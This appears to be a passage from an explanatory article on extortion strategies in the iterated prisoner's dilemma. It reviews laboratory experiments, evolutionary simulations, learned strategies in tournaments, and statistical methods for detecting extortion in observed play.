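People can also extort each other. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, 102 students played 49 rounds in pairs, with the same payoffs as in the 2014 experiment. Some pairs played without a bonus. In others, one player or either player could win €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead.

| | No bonus | One player could win it | Either player could win it |
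| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Cooperation rate | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Cents per round, without the bonus | 23.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |

Without a bonus, nine players behaved like generous strategists and none clearly behaved like extortioners. Players who behaved like extortioners in the bonus games earned less from the game itself than the generous players' partners did. Extortion paid only because of the bonus, which was worth more than the €9.30 or so that a typical player earned over all 49 rounds. The extortioners' partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds.

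The evidence that these players were extortioners is weaker than it is for the computer programs. The researchers selected players who had finished at least 10% ahead, so those players were bound to outscore their partners. The researchers also note that the behaviour wasn't strict extortion. When both players could win the bonus, some of the extortion-like players fell behind at low levels of cooperation, as a weak extortioner with a baseline above P would.

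Bargaining power can replace the bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player played the prisoner's dilemma against two others at once for 60 rounds. In one version, this player could swap a partner for a waiting substitute every ten rounds, and whoever was waiting earned nothing.

Of the 29 players who could replace their partners, 13 cooperated clearly less than their partners while still keeping it in the partners' interest to cooperate. Only 1 of the 17 players without this power did so. The 13 extortioners averaged 2.71 points per interaction, compared with 2.21 for the other 16 players who could replace partners. The extortioners' partners averaged 1.61. Refusing to cooperate was a poor option for these partners, since the least cooperative ones spent more time sitting out.

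Responses to extortion also depend on what the opponent can observe. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, had 112 students play a trust game in which only one of the two roles can earn more than the mutual-cooperation payoff of 4. A player in that role can extort by cooperating just often enough that the other player still does best by cooperating. Partners changed every round.

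When the other player could see how often a partner had cooperated, 10 of 29 players in the stronger role averaged more than 4. When students instead submitted a strategy for a computer to play, 17 of 29 did. When the other player could see only the partner's last move, nobody did. Someone who sees a single defection can't tell whether the partner usually cooperates or has stopped cooperating, and so can't enforce a particular rate of cooperation.

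D'Arcangelo and colleagues call a strategy extortionate if it earns more than the mutual-cooperation payoff when the opponent plays a best reply to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, every strategy with χ above 1 and a baseline below R meets this definition, so the definition covers both weak and strong extortion.

### Evolving populations

In models of evolution, players copy strategies that score well against the whole population, including other users of the same strategy. A payoff-controlling strategy earns its baseline against its own copies, so strong extortioners earn only P from each other, while generous players earn R.

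The size of the population decides how much this matters. Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2012 that win-stay lose-shift always outscores extortioners in the donation game if the population has more than χ + 1 players. The hardest case for it is a single win-stay lose-shift player among M − 1 extortioners:

- The newcomer earns some payoff u from each of the M − 1 extortioners, or (M − 1)u in total.
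- Each extortioner earns χu from the newcomer and nothing from the other extortioners.

The newcomer is therefore ahead when M − 1 exceeds χ. With χ = 3, five players are enough. In a population of two, the extortioner's only rival is its opponent, so it just has to outscore that opponent.

They also ran simulations in which new players could adopt any memory-one strategy. With their parameter values, evolution favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, extortioners still helped cooperation to get started. An extortioner does as well as a constant defector when the two meet, so extortioners can replace defectors by chance, and win-stay lose-shift can then replace the extortioners.

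Extortion did better when the players came from two separate populations, such as hosts and their microbes, where extortioners never met each other. In one simulation in which the microbes evolved faster, the hosts learned to extort and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slower-adapting population had the advantage, just as a player who holds firm does in a match between two individuals.

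Stewart and Plotkin tracked how the baseline evolved in 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players. They used the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, where P is 0 and R is 2. Each population began with a strong extortion strategy. Occasionally a player tried a strategy with a slightly different baseline and a randomly chosen factor, and the population adopted it with a probability that depended on the payoffs. The mean baseline rose from P to R and stayed there.

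They also worked out which payoff-controlling strategies resist replacement. They call a strategy evolutionarily robust if no single newcomer can take over a population of N players with a probability above 1/N, which is the chance that a newcomer with no advantage would have. When payoffs have only a weak effect on copying, a strategy is robust exactly when its baseline is R and

χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1)

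The limit on χ comes from comparing how far each player's payoff falls below R. If a newcomer earns R − a against a generous resident, the resident earns R − χa. Under weak selection, the newcomer's loss is weighted by 2N − 1 and the resident's by N + 1, so the resident resists replacement only if χ(N + 1) is at most 2N − 1. For N = 100, χ can be at most 1.97, and for very large populations the limit is 2. Above the limit, a generous player loses too much to defectors to resist them.

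Any strategy with a baseline below R fails this test in populations of more than two players. A strategy with a baseline of 1.9 in this game takes little from cooperative opponents, but it can still be replaced by a suitable generous strategy, as strong extortion can. The result assumes that everyone meets everyone else and that new strategies arise rarely.

### Learning programs and tournaments

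Su and colleagues' *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) tested a learned strategy against eight payoff-controlling strategies defined by their baseline and slope. Four were strong extortioners with factors of 2, 2, 3 and 4. Two were generous with a factor of 2, and two were equalizers, one fixing the opponent's payoff at 1 and the other at 2.

The eight strategies took no part in the training. Learning programs trained by playing 20-round games against each other and against seven well-known strategies, including tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Their reward depended mostly on their own points, with a bonus for not losing the match. The most successful strategy they learned uses the previous two rounds. It normally copies the opponent's last move, but it cooperates after two mutual defections in a row.

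The learned strategy does not beat extortioners. In an endless game against Press and Dyson's example with χ = 3, it averages 1.51 points per round and the extortioner 2.52. But two copies of the learned strategy quickly settle into mutual cooperation and earn 3 points each per round, while two copies of the extortioner end up earning 1 each.

In an evolving population of several thousand players, the learned strategy eventually replaced all the others. When the researchers left it out, three strategies survived, and the only payoff-controlling one among them was generous. All four strong extortioners almost disappeared.

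The tournament of 204 strategies by Knight and colleagues allows a more direct comparison of baselines. It included an extortionate and a generous strategy with the same factor of 2, as well as an equalizer halfway between them:

| Strategy | Baseline | Factor | Share of matches won | Points per round | Rank by points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extort-2 | 1 | 2 | 85.1% | 1.82 | 200 |
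| ZD-SET-2 | 2 | Infinite | 45.1% | 1.98 | 168 |
| ZD-GTFT-2 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 2.72 | 31 |

The generous strategy never won a match but earned 0.90 more per round than Extort-2. The ranking depends on which strategies take part, and many of the 204 here reward cooperation and punish defection. Extort-2 would do better in a field of constant cooperators.

The highest-scoring strategies, several of which came from programs trained to maximise points, cooperated with each other and exploited weaker opponents. A fixed extortioner can't do this because it treats every opponent alike. The Gambler from Chen and Fu's analysis came fourth, with 2.91 points per round.

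### Detecting extortion in observed play

An opponent who wants to resist extortion first has to recognise it. Knight and colleagues compare X's observed probabilities with the nearest ones that fit strong extortion. This method works well when X is a strong extortioner. In matches of 2,000 rounds, it recovered an extortion factor of 2.00 for Extort-2.

Because the method assumes l = P, it can misclassify weak extortion as strong. For example, the strategy (12/13, 15/26, 9/26, 1/13) has l = 2 and χ = 3. Even when the four probabilities are known exactly, the method gives it a factor of 1.52 with an error of 0.006, below the average of 0.019 for Extort-2 in the tournament. An observer would therefore take it for a strong extortioner with a small factor. The method also assigned a factor of 2.4 to ZD-SET-2, which is an equalizer and forces no finite factor.

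An observer can avoid this mistake by also estimating the baseline l, using the formula that gives it as a weighted average of P and R. For the strategy above, the formula correctly gives 2. But it requires an estimate of p4, which an observer can get only if both players sometimes defect in the same round. This never happens against a constant cooperator, so an observer of that game could not tell a weak extortioner from a strong one.

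Even when mutual defection occurs, the observer may have to wait to see a weak extortioner cooperate in the next round. With p4 = 1/13, there is about a one-in-five chance that it defects after all of the first 20 mutual defections.
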